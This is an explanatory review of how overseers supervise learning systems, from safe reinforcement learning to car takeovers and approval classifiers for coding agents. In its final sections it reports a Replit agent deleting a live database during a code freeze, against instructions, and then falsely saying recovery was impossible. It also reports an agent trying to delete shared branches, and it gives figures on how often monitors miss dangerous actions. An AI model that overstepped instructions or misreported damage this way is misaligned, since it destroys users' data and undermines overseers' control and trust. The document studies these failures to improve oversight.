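Here σ limits how overoptimistic the risk estimates can be at each step, and ε is how far the learner falls short of the best policy for the altered task. The risk is the chance of a catastrophe before the run ends, when each step has probability 1 − γ of being the last.

The guarantee requires very thorough learning. With γ = 0.99, a backup with a 1% risk, an η of 0.0001 and exact risk estimates, the first two terms add up to 2%. Total reward can reach 100 points, so a learner within 1% of the best policy may have an ε of 1. With a penalty of 1, the bound then exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. Raising the penalty to 100 divides the last term by 100 and lowers the bound to 3%, but Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make the learner's estimates erratic.

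The method also lowers performance if the best policy passes through situations in which the program would intervene. With γ = 0.99, if the best policy has a 1% chance of triggering an intervention, it could be up to 2 points better than the learner's, again out of 100.

The guarantee also requires that wherever the overseer blocks an action, the learner has another action that the overseer would allow. This matters if the overseer plans to leave. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for entering a tunnel in which its only remaining action is fatal, and the overseer rescues it there at a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.9, entering is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and staying out is worth 0. The robot therefore enters every time and relies on the rescue, so entering becomes fatal once the overseer has gone. A penalty of 100 keeps the robot out of this tunnel, but if the fatal action comes 44 steps after the reward,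 discounting reduces the penalty to 0.97 and the robot enters again.

This probably happened in one of their experiments, where a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule blocked any action predicted to move that part outside a slightly narrower range. The robot never left the permitted range in training but was consistently unsafe afterward, likely because the rule sometimes intervened when no acceptable action was left. Robots trained with overseers that planned several steps ahead were also safe on their own. Safe behavior under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how a learner will behave without it, especially if the overseer tends to step in at the last moment.

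### A teacher who rescues the student

An overseer can also withdraw in stages, as a parent does by replacing training wheels with elbow pads. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) built an automatic teacher with a fixed set of rescues. Each rescue has trigger states and a rule for returning the learner to safety. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task, but whoever designs the rescues must know something about where the dangers are.

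Training is safe if the trigger states completely surround the dangerous ones, so that the teacher always rescues the student before it reaches them. For the student to be safe after the teacher leaves, there must also be a limit on how often it can be rescued. A policy learned with the teacher is acceptable if its expected number of rescues and failures combined is no more than the number of failures allowed without the teacher, which counts every rescue as a failure that would otherwise have happened.

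The kind of rescue affects what the student learns. In a grid world where the student had to cross a partly frozen lake, a "soft" rescue returned it to its previous position, and a "hard" rescue sent it back to the start. Students who had only hard rescues did not explore enough to reach the goal. Students who had only soft rescues reached it but stopped improving, because training let them recover from mistakes that would have ended a real attempt. Over the course of working with 30 students, the teacher learned to begin with soft rescues and switch to hard ones once the student earned enough reward and needed few enough rescues. Students taught this way did better than those who had only one kind of rescue.

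In the game Lunar Lander, where the student has to land a spacecraft, the two rescues differed in how much room they left around the landing pad. The teacher learned to start with the one that left less room and then switch to the other.

| Rescue | Failures in training | Successful landings afterward | Failures afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,229 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
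| Wide | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

Staged rescue cut the average number of training failures from 1,229 to 1.6 with little loss of skill. But at a failure rate of 10.5%, a student flying alone would average more failures in its first 16 landings than in all its training. For a real spacecraft, the teacher should not leave at that point.

Training the teacher also carried risk, because Turchetta and colleagues scored each finished student by running it in the original environment with no rescue available. They describe a protected version of this test but did not use it in the experiments. The teacher's plan can be reused, though, since it also worked for students with noisy sensors or a simpler network.

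### Takeovers instead of rewards

So far, the learner has had a task reward in addition to the overseer's actions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the task reward. The action just before a human takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0, so the learner's only goal is to make takeovers rare and late.

One example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that imitates the driver will brake at the last moment, while one that tries to avoid takeovers will learn to stay out of situations that require emergency braking. The overseer can therefore be bad at the task, as long as the timing of takeovers reflects how bad the learner's actions are. In simulated tasks, learning to avoid takeovers did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, an established method in which the learner imitates an expert's corrections.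 The advantage was larger when the expert was less skilled.

The assumption about timing is weakest when the overseer is inattentive. A near miss that the overseer doesn't notice scores 0, the same as good driving. The method also makes avoiding intervention the learner's only objective. If driving where the overseer has a poor view reduced takeovers, it would improve the learner's score, just as better driving would.

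*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) records both the human's action and the robot's overridden action at each takeover. Training pushes the value of the human's action toward +1 and that of the overridden action toward −1, so a single block would teach the railway robot that the bridge is good and the tracks are bad. The learner spreads these values to earlier situations, as in ordinary reinforcement learning but without any reward, and also imitates the human's actions directly. Unlike the method of Luo and colleagues, this method treats the human's corrections as good actions, so it needs a more skilled overseer.

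They trained two real robots from scratch, a four-legged one and a wheeled delivery robot. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of human supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. For comparison, they trained other robots to imitate a similar amount of recorded human control. These are the success rates over 20 trials for the delivery robot in a corridor, using only camera images:

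| Task | Imitation | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In a second task, the robots had to follow a person at a distance. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns it had never seen in training. The imitator always failed on those turns. The delivery robot succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on how the person moved.

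This is remarkable for 7 minutes of human attention, but it does not yet justify removing the human. The delivery robot still collided or got stuck in 10% of its encounters with a walking person. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

### Handing the takeovers to a learned agent

UniIntervene++, the October 2026 robot-arm system of Lin and colleagues described earlier, goes further by using a learned scheduler to decide when one of two automatic controllers takes over. The arm was trained on five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. After 29 to 131 minutes of training per task, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on average, compared with 84% when a human made all the corrections.

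The USB task took 29 minutes, and the human was in control for about 17 seconds of that. At the rate of the human-corrected system, the human would have been in control for about 15 minutes. The human mostly took over early in training, when the learner was more likely to get into unsafe situations.

The automatic controllers and the human together still controlled 56% of all training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed routine for each of two tasks, the success rate fell to zero on both, because the learner almost never had a success to learn from. Part of the human effort had therefore moved from correcting the robot to programming it.

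The learner could easily become dependent on help this good. To prevent this, the method lengthens the learner's unassisted stretches after several good performances in a row and shortens them when the arm strays too far from a demonstrated path. In the ring task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate when working alone rose from 0% to 88%.

The learner itself is not penalized for a takeover, and it stores the controllers' actions as ordinary experience. This is like crediting the executed action in the railway example, which left the robot knowing nothing about the tracks. The arm avoids that problem because it often carries out its own choices and sees them fail. If it fails to fold a towel, it can try again, but the railway robot cannot learn about the tracks through failed attempts.

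## How reliable the overseer must be and how often it must act

When Lin and colleagues trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug, a human controlled the arm for about 17 seconds out of 29 minutes. That figure doesn't measure how long the human had to pay attention or how likely they were to catch a dangerous action.

### Four rates

Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The attempt rate is how often the learner proposes a catastrophic action, per action taken.
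- The query rate is how often the learner asks for help.
- The block rate is how often the overseer steps in unasked, including false alarms.
- The watching share is the fraction of the time that somebody has to pay attention.

An overseer who rarely has to act may still have to watch constantly. Once the Pong learner of Saunders and colleagues had mastered the game, it attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 frames and never asked for help. Over 100 million frames, a human overseer would have to block about 1,000 actions. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the blocking would take 13 minutes, but the human would have to watch for two and a half years because nothing indicates in advance which actions will need blocking. Lin and colleagues note that systems for learning from human intervention generally leave the operator to monitor the learner, decide when to intervene, and make the correction.

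Many software agents in use today also run with frequent human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened.

According to Saunders and colleagues, a trigger that lets the human overseer stop watching must, for any new kind of catastrophe, either block the action or make sure the human is watching. If the trigger misses 1% of dangerous actions, the system misses at least 1%, however good the human is. If the environment allows delays, the trigger can hold back any action that might lead somewhere new until the human has judged it. The human can then work through a queue instead of being ready at every moment, but the trigger must be just as reliable.

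Improving the rule that triggers human review can save more labor than improving the learner. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the second needed 29.6%, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out for review.

### When the overseer can act only if asked

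In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent chooses at each step to "play" or "ask", and a human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. By design, the human cannot override an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the agent and the human each have private information, so a request for help can be evidence of danger. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous, and the agent asks for help with 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. An action the agent asks about then has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. If checking loses 5 points and an uncorrected dangerous action loses 100, checking is worthwhile after a request, when the expected loss from not checking is about 15 points, but not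 for an average action, when it is 1 point. The human must choose whether to check before learning whether the agent asked, but the choice only takes effect if it did, so the human can choose as though it had.

If the agent asks at random, a request carries no information, so the human has no reason to check. Even when requests are informative, the human can do nothing about the 10% of dangerous actions that the agent takes without asking.

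### From miss rate to catastrophes

If an overseer checks every action, the expected number of catastrophes is

actions × attempt rate × miss rate.

A learner that takes 100 million actions and attempts a catastrophe in 1 of every 100,000 will make 1,000 attempts. An overseer who misses 1 in 100 attempts lets about ten through. An overseer who misses 1 in 1,000 lets one through on average, and has a 63% chance of letting through at least one. To keep the chance of any catastrophe at 1%, the overseer can miss only about 1 in 100,000.

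According to the formula, if the learner attempts a tenth as many catastrophes, the overseer can miss ten times as large a share of them without letting more catastrophes through. But a careful learner also gives the overseer fewer examples to learn from, which is why the human labor needed to train the Blocker grew as the learner became safer. The relevant miss rate also depends on which catastrophes the learner attempts. In Road Runner, reward drew the learner toward the Blocker's mistakes, so a miss rate measured earlier in training would have been far too low.

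### Testing for one miss in 100,000

An overseer must stop about 300,000 attempted catastrophes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 100,000. If the true miss rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent attempts is about e^(−n/100,000), which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. If one miss occurs during the test, the required number of attempts rises to about 474,000.

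A learner that attempts one catastrophe per 100,000 actions needs 30 billion actions to produce 300,000 attempts, which is 300 times the length of the run the test is supposed to make safe. At 0.8 seconds per action, a human would need about 760 years to check them all. If someone can stage the 300,000 attempts harmlessly, checking them takes 67 hours, but the result then depends on how closely the staged attempts resemble real ones.

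Self-driving cars pose the same problem. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that it would take an impractical number of miles to show a very low rate of catastrophic failures through driving alone. This is one reason engineers combine test results with other evidence, such as near misses.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to draw cautious conclusions from a record with no failures. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that the overseer's miss rate is at most 1 in a million, and states no other belief. After 300,000 attempts without a miss, the chance of a miss in the next 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.5% by their formula. But if the assessor states no prior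 belief, no number of attempts without a miss is enough, because nothing rules out starting with certainty that the miss rate is high, and test results can't change a belief held with certainty. Assessors therefore need some other reason to trust the overseer besides testing, such as knowledge of how it works.

These calculations assume independent attempts, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work where small departures from independence had a significant effect. Suppose the 300,000 attempts consist of 300 situations, each repeated 1,000 times, and the correlation between results in the same situation is 0.1. The test is then equivalent to 300,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 3,000 independent attempts, which only supports a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester therefore needs many different dangerous situations, and thinking of new ones is harder than repeating the same ones.

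Clustered misses can also lower the chance of any catastrophe without changing the expected number. Suppose that in one run out of 100,000, the learner enters a situation where the overseer misses all 1,000 attempts, and that the overseer never misses otherwise. The expected number of catastrophes per run is still 0.01, but the chance of having any is 0.001% instead of 1%. For harm that must not happen even once, this is an improvement. But the lower chance is hard to confirm by testing, since a tester who doesn't know about that situation will almost certainly see no misses.

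### False alarms

In the same run of 100 million actions, all but 1,000 are harmless. An overseer who wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about a million false alarms, or 1,000 for every real attempt. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take a person about 2,800 hours. The false-alarm rate would also have to be about 1 in 100,000 for even half the alarms to be real.

The block rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the learner is, because doubling the number of catastrophes it attempts would raise the number of alarms by only 0.1%.

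A second check that can only release actions the first check stopped can reduce false alarms, but it adds misses. In Claude Code's automatic check, for example, the second stage released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. A second check that can only block actions reduces misses but adds false alarms.

### Overseers who miss the same things

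If either of two overseers can block an action, a catastrophe gets through only when both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of such shared errors as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, two independent overseers both miss 0.5% of attempts. With a correlation of 0.25, they both miss about 2.1%. In the worst case, the better overseer misses only things that the other one also misses, and the joint rate is 5%, so the second overseer adds nothing.

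Correlation between overseers' misses matters even more when misses are rare. If two independent overseers each missed about 1 in 316, both would miss about 1 in 100,000. With a correlation of 0.25, both would miss about 1 in 1,250. To get back to 1 in 100,000 at that correlation, each would have to miss only about 1 in 25,000, so adding the second overseer reduces misses only fourfold.

Correlations of this size are common among AI models. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 models of very different sizes and had each pair judge the same true and false statements. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25 when the judgments came from the models' answers, and 0.28 when they came from classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements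 that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

Adding more models helps less and less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and at the same average correlation no number of models could provide more than about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different models did help somewhat, because their errors were less correlated (0.24 on average) than those of two models that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39).

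These experiments involved ordinary errors on language tasks, so errors about rare dangers could be more or less correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, which is an unfavorable trend for oversight.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives both overseers a statement and its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both overseers accept both statements, they share an error. A tester could similarly ask whether an action is safe and, separately, whether it is dangerous. But two overseers who consistently call a dangerous action safe would pass this test.

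### Four kinds of competence

The overseer may need to act safely itself, recognize danger in someone else's action, recognize it in time, and have a safe action to substitute. A single miss rate does not measure these abilities separately.

An overseer who never causes a catastrophe may still fail to prevent one. For example, a careful system administrator who only uses familiar commands may never delete a database, yet approve a long script that deletes one. Cohen and Hutter raise this concern about overseers who have to step in unasked. An overseer may also recognize a bad action without being able to do the task, as when a passenger who can't drive sees that the car is heading for a wall. In Kosoy's essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, the advisor almost always rejects a wrong code but would take far too long to find the right one.

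Whether the overseer recognizes a dangerous action also depends on what it is shown. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch an error in the details of a command, while one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Even an overseer who recognizes every danger can be too slow to prevent it. In its theory, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models the overseer as an emergency stop whose probability of intervening depends only on the current state and action, so there is no reaction time. The experiments also include overseers who react late, as people do. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 meters during a one-second delay, so even an overseer with perfect judgment can't keep it from hitting an obstacle closer than that.

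The last requirement is that whatever the overseer substitutes for the learner's action must prevent the catastrophe. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with a separate recovery controller that took over whenever a robot strayed too far from standing upright. A fixed measure of distance decided when to take over, so detection was not the difficulty, but 8.7% of takeovers on one four-legged robot still ended in a fall. The controller took over early, often when no fall was imminent, so its failure rate in real emergencies was probably higher.

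In the formula for expected catastrophes, a failed rescue counts as a miss. If the overseer misses a share m of attempts and its substitute fails in a share f of the rest, the effective miss rate is m + (1 − m)f. If f is 8.7%, the effective miss rate is 8.7% even when the overseer detects every attempt.

An imperfect overseer can still be well worth having. Daneshmand and colleagues found that an imperfect recovery controller reduced falls on one simulated robot 43-fold compared with ordinary training. The reduction was only twofold for a single training run when they included the falls it took to train the controller. On another simulated robot, bad enough controllers caused about three times as many falls as having no controller. They therefore recommend measuring how often a controller prevents a fall before using it in training.

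Human overseers also need permission and willingness to act. For example, a night-shift operator may see that a payment system is sending money to the wrong accounts and know how to stop it, but lack the authority to shut it down. More training wouldn't solve this problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts permission and willingness as part of an overseer's capability, along with skill and awareness of the situation, and separately considers whether a workable intervention exists.

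### What each approach asks of the overseer

In methods based on delegation, the overseer mainly needs to act safely, and the learner must recognize when to ask. The overseer can still cause a catastrophe by making a mistake when asked, and the expected number of these catastrophes is the number of queries times the chance of a mistake on each. A human who blocks the learner's actions must recognize a dangerous action, stop it in time and substitute a safe one. A shield's designer must recognize the dangers in advance.

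| Approach | What the overseer must know | Guarantee | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a sane advisor | Which actions do no permanent damage and, some of the time, which is best | Average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero | Delegations grow at most as the fourth root of the horizon |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | How to act safely, following a policy simple enough to learn | Average loss compared with the mentor approaches zero | Queries grow more slowly than the number of steps, but only barely in many dimensions |
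| Pessimism | How to act safely from wherever the learner has ended up | The learner eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and is probably never the first to cause a given event | The chance of asking approaches zero, with no known rate |
| Human blocking, then a Blocker | How to recognize imminent danger and avert it | None | A human watches every step until the Blocker takes over, which takes longer the rarer attempts are |
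| Shield | Everything that could happen after each action, and a rule that defines safety | The learner never breaks the rule | None during operation |

Each guarantee assumes that the method's other premises hold, such as a correct hypothesis on the learner's list or a reliable measure of distance.

A less competent advisor may also have to help more often. In Kosoy's bound, with four actions and a fixed horizon, reducing the advisor's minimum chance of taking the best action from 10% to 1% raises the limit on delegations about 4.5-fold. The theorem requires the advisor to be perfectly safe, so it gives no similar tradeoff for safety.

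The kind of mistakes an overseer makes matters, as well as how many. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners who took evidence from unreliable experts. An expert who made random mistakes was, at worst, no help. But an expert who usually acted as if the world were different from how it really was could leave the learner worse off than having no expert, because the learner came to believe the world was that way. These experiments measured lost reward, not catastrophes, but a learner that uses its overseer's behavior to infer which actions are safe could be misled in the same way.

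## How well people oversee cars and software agents

Self-driving cars and software agents that run commands already do most of their work alone, while people step in to prevent harm. Figures published by operators and researchers show that people are poor at spotting a rare danger in a long run of safe behavior, both on the road and in a series of commands.

### Watching a car that drives itself

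With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary, even without an alert. With conditional automation, the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on requests for drivers to take over. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 meters. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially.

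An average also doesn't show that the slowest drivers need much longer than the rest. An earlier warning helps them up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm.

In real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lane. Even a driver who responds in time may not have regained control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which some drivers managed to brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

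All these times are measured from a warning. If the car fails without one, the driver has to notice the problem first. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator with 45 people, mostly young men, who each took five 25-minute drives through a city. The car handled everything for 22 of them, while the other 23 had to take over five times per drive, each time with a four-second warning. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to react to a construction barrier and gave no warning. A driver at the speed limit would hit the barrier nearly six seconds after reaching the 10 km/h sign in front of it.

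| Response to the silent failure | Never had to take over (22) | Had practice at taking over (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The drivers with practice reacted significantly earlier. There were too few crashes to compare, and Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, without assigning people at random.

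Both groups drove with a gaze monitor that warned them if they looked away from the road for five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds out of thirty. Both groups looked away about 20% of the time, so one could not tell from that figure alone which group was less prepared to intervene.

The result matters for overseeing any system that keeps improving, because expected harm depends on the attempt rate times the miss rate, and here the miss rate seems to rise as attempts become rarer. If near collisions and crashes count as misses, the practiced drivers missed 17% of failures and the others missed 36%. On those figures, a more reliable car would be safer overall only if it failed less than half as often.

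Drivers' attention also lapses on real roads. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist in which people paid less attention to the road than when driving manually. Distraction increased over time in two of the three groups. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

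The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles in 2024. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered, and that the driver monitoring system missed glances away from the road. The NTSB also named alcohol impairment in the probable cause of one crash.

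Psychologists call a decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) presents evidence that people became worse at detecting critical events in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring, contrary to some critics' view that the decrement is a product of artificial laboratory tasks.

### Answering a car that asks

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to notice danger. The car handles emergencies itself and contacts a remote assistant when it detects an ambiguous situation. Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and other operators described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

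When a Waymo car sends a question, an available assistant looks at the scene and answers, usually within seconds. Assistants do not otherwise monitor the cars. The questions range from whether the car is clean to how it could get around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, settles most questions before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice. Aurora says its driverless trucks would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if no one replied. Tesla lets its assistants steer a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

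Remote assistance takes far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. All seven operators refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office.

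An assistant doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case something happens, because each request directs their attention to a specific question, but they can still answer it wrongly. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

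The car stopped, recognized that it was unsure and asked before acting, as a learner should under the theory of delegation. The assistant overseeing it made the mistake, and the outcome was worse than if nobody had answered. The car could reject bad advice, but that didn't prevent the error here, presumably because the car was unsure about the same fact that the assistant got wrong.

Requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended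 its service about an hour later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send them less often.

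The query bounds described earlier limit the total over a whole run, but a human team also needs enough capacity for the busiest hour. One event can trigger queries from every car at once, so a low average is little help in planning for that hour.

### Approving an agent's commands

In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. The user sees the proposed action and can allow or refuse it, and can also choose not to be asked again.

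Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The study described earlier is better evidence. Its paid testers stopped only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them.

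The same study suggests that human approval adds little to an automatic check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through.

The drivers in the simulator improved with practice, but the testers got worse with every batch of prompts. This may be because each takeover request required the driver to act, while almost every approval prompt requires only a click. If so, adding prompts for harmless actions would make an overseer less reliable.

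Users examine plans more closely than individual requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of the requests. A plan is easier to judge than a long series of commands, but users may also reject a plan because they dislike its design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

Many people turn off permission prompts, especially as they gain experience. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode with no prompts, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop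 checking each action and instead step in when something looks wrong, as a driver must with partial automation.

### Letting a program review the actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with the two-stage classifier described earlier. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers so that the classifier only has to review some of them:

- Reading and searching files needs no review, because it changes nothing. Users can also exempt narrow types of action.
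- Edits to files inside the project need no review either, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions.
- The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier evaluates whether an action is irreversible based on what the action would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier receives the state of the project, which shows whether there are any unsaved changes.

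The classifier's decision also depends on what the user asked for. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only their own copies. The classifier's rules would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent.

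How many dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |

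The last row comes from a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They gave the agent routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service, without making clear how much it was allowed to do. The system also blocked 20% of the harmless actions, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own traffic. Some of the misses were actions that the classifier never reviewed. Another Claude model decided which actions were dangerous, with some human checking, and the scenarios were much more ambiguous than ordinary work. Even so, the result shows that a low miss rate on obvious dangers is weak evidence of a low miss rate when the danger depends on what the user meant.

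Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It graded harm from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for permanent damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7. Of the manual-approval sessions, 6.3% contained an action of grade 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given their agents different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

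It is clearer that auto mode saves people's attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default.

### An agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with a coding agent from Replit, whose platform also hosted the application and its database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he had worked with the agent for nine days on an interface to a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code. The agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

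During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's real data. When Lemkin asked about restoring it, the agent said this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post quoted by LatestLY.

Replit had no safeguard separating the development database, where the agent could safely make mistakes, from the production database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The company began separating the two databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without putting live code at risk (Fortune, 2025).

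Lemkin's instructions were clear, but nothing enforced them. The freeze was a message to the agent, which could still change the data. A separate database would have protected the data without anyone watching, even if the agent ignored every instruction.

Backups kept the deleted data from being lost permanently. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that, according to Masad, Replit had backups that users could restore with one click. The backups nearly went unused because the agent misreported the damage. An overseer therefore needs to be able to check, without relying on the agent, what can be recovered.

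### Making mistakes reversible

With backups, there are fewer kinds of action that an overseer must never miss. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 destructive deletions and the reviewer misses 17% of them, or 170. If backups restore the data in 99% of cases, fewer than two of those deletions are permanent. Without backups, the reviewer would need a miss rate of about 0.17% to do as well.

This calculation assumes that the backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the reviewer. If the agent can delete both the data and the backup with one command, both protections fail when the reviewer misses that command. Restoring an old copy also loses any later changes, so a shop with nightly backups could lose a day's orders.

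An agent can work freely on a staging copy, which is a duplicate of the live system. A person then has to approve only the transfer of finished changes to the live system. This replaces many small decisions with one larger one, closer to the plans that users already examine more carefully. But the copy may differ from the live system, so a change that worked on the copy can still damage the live system.

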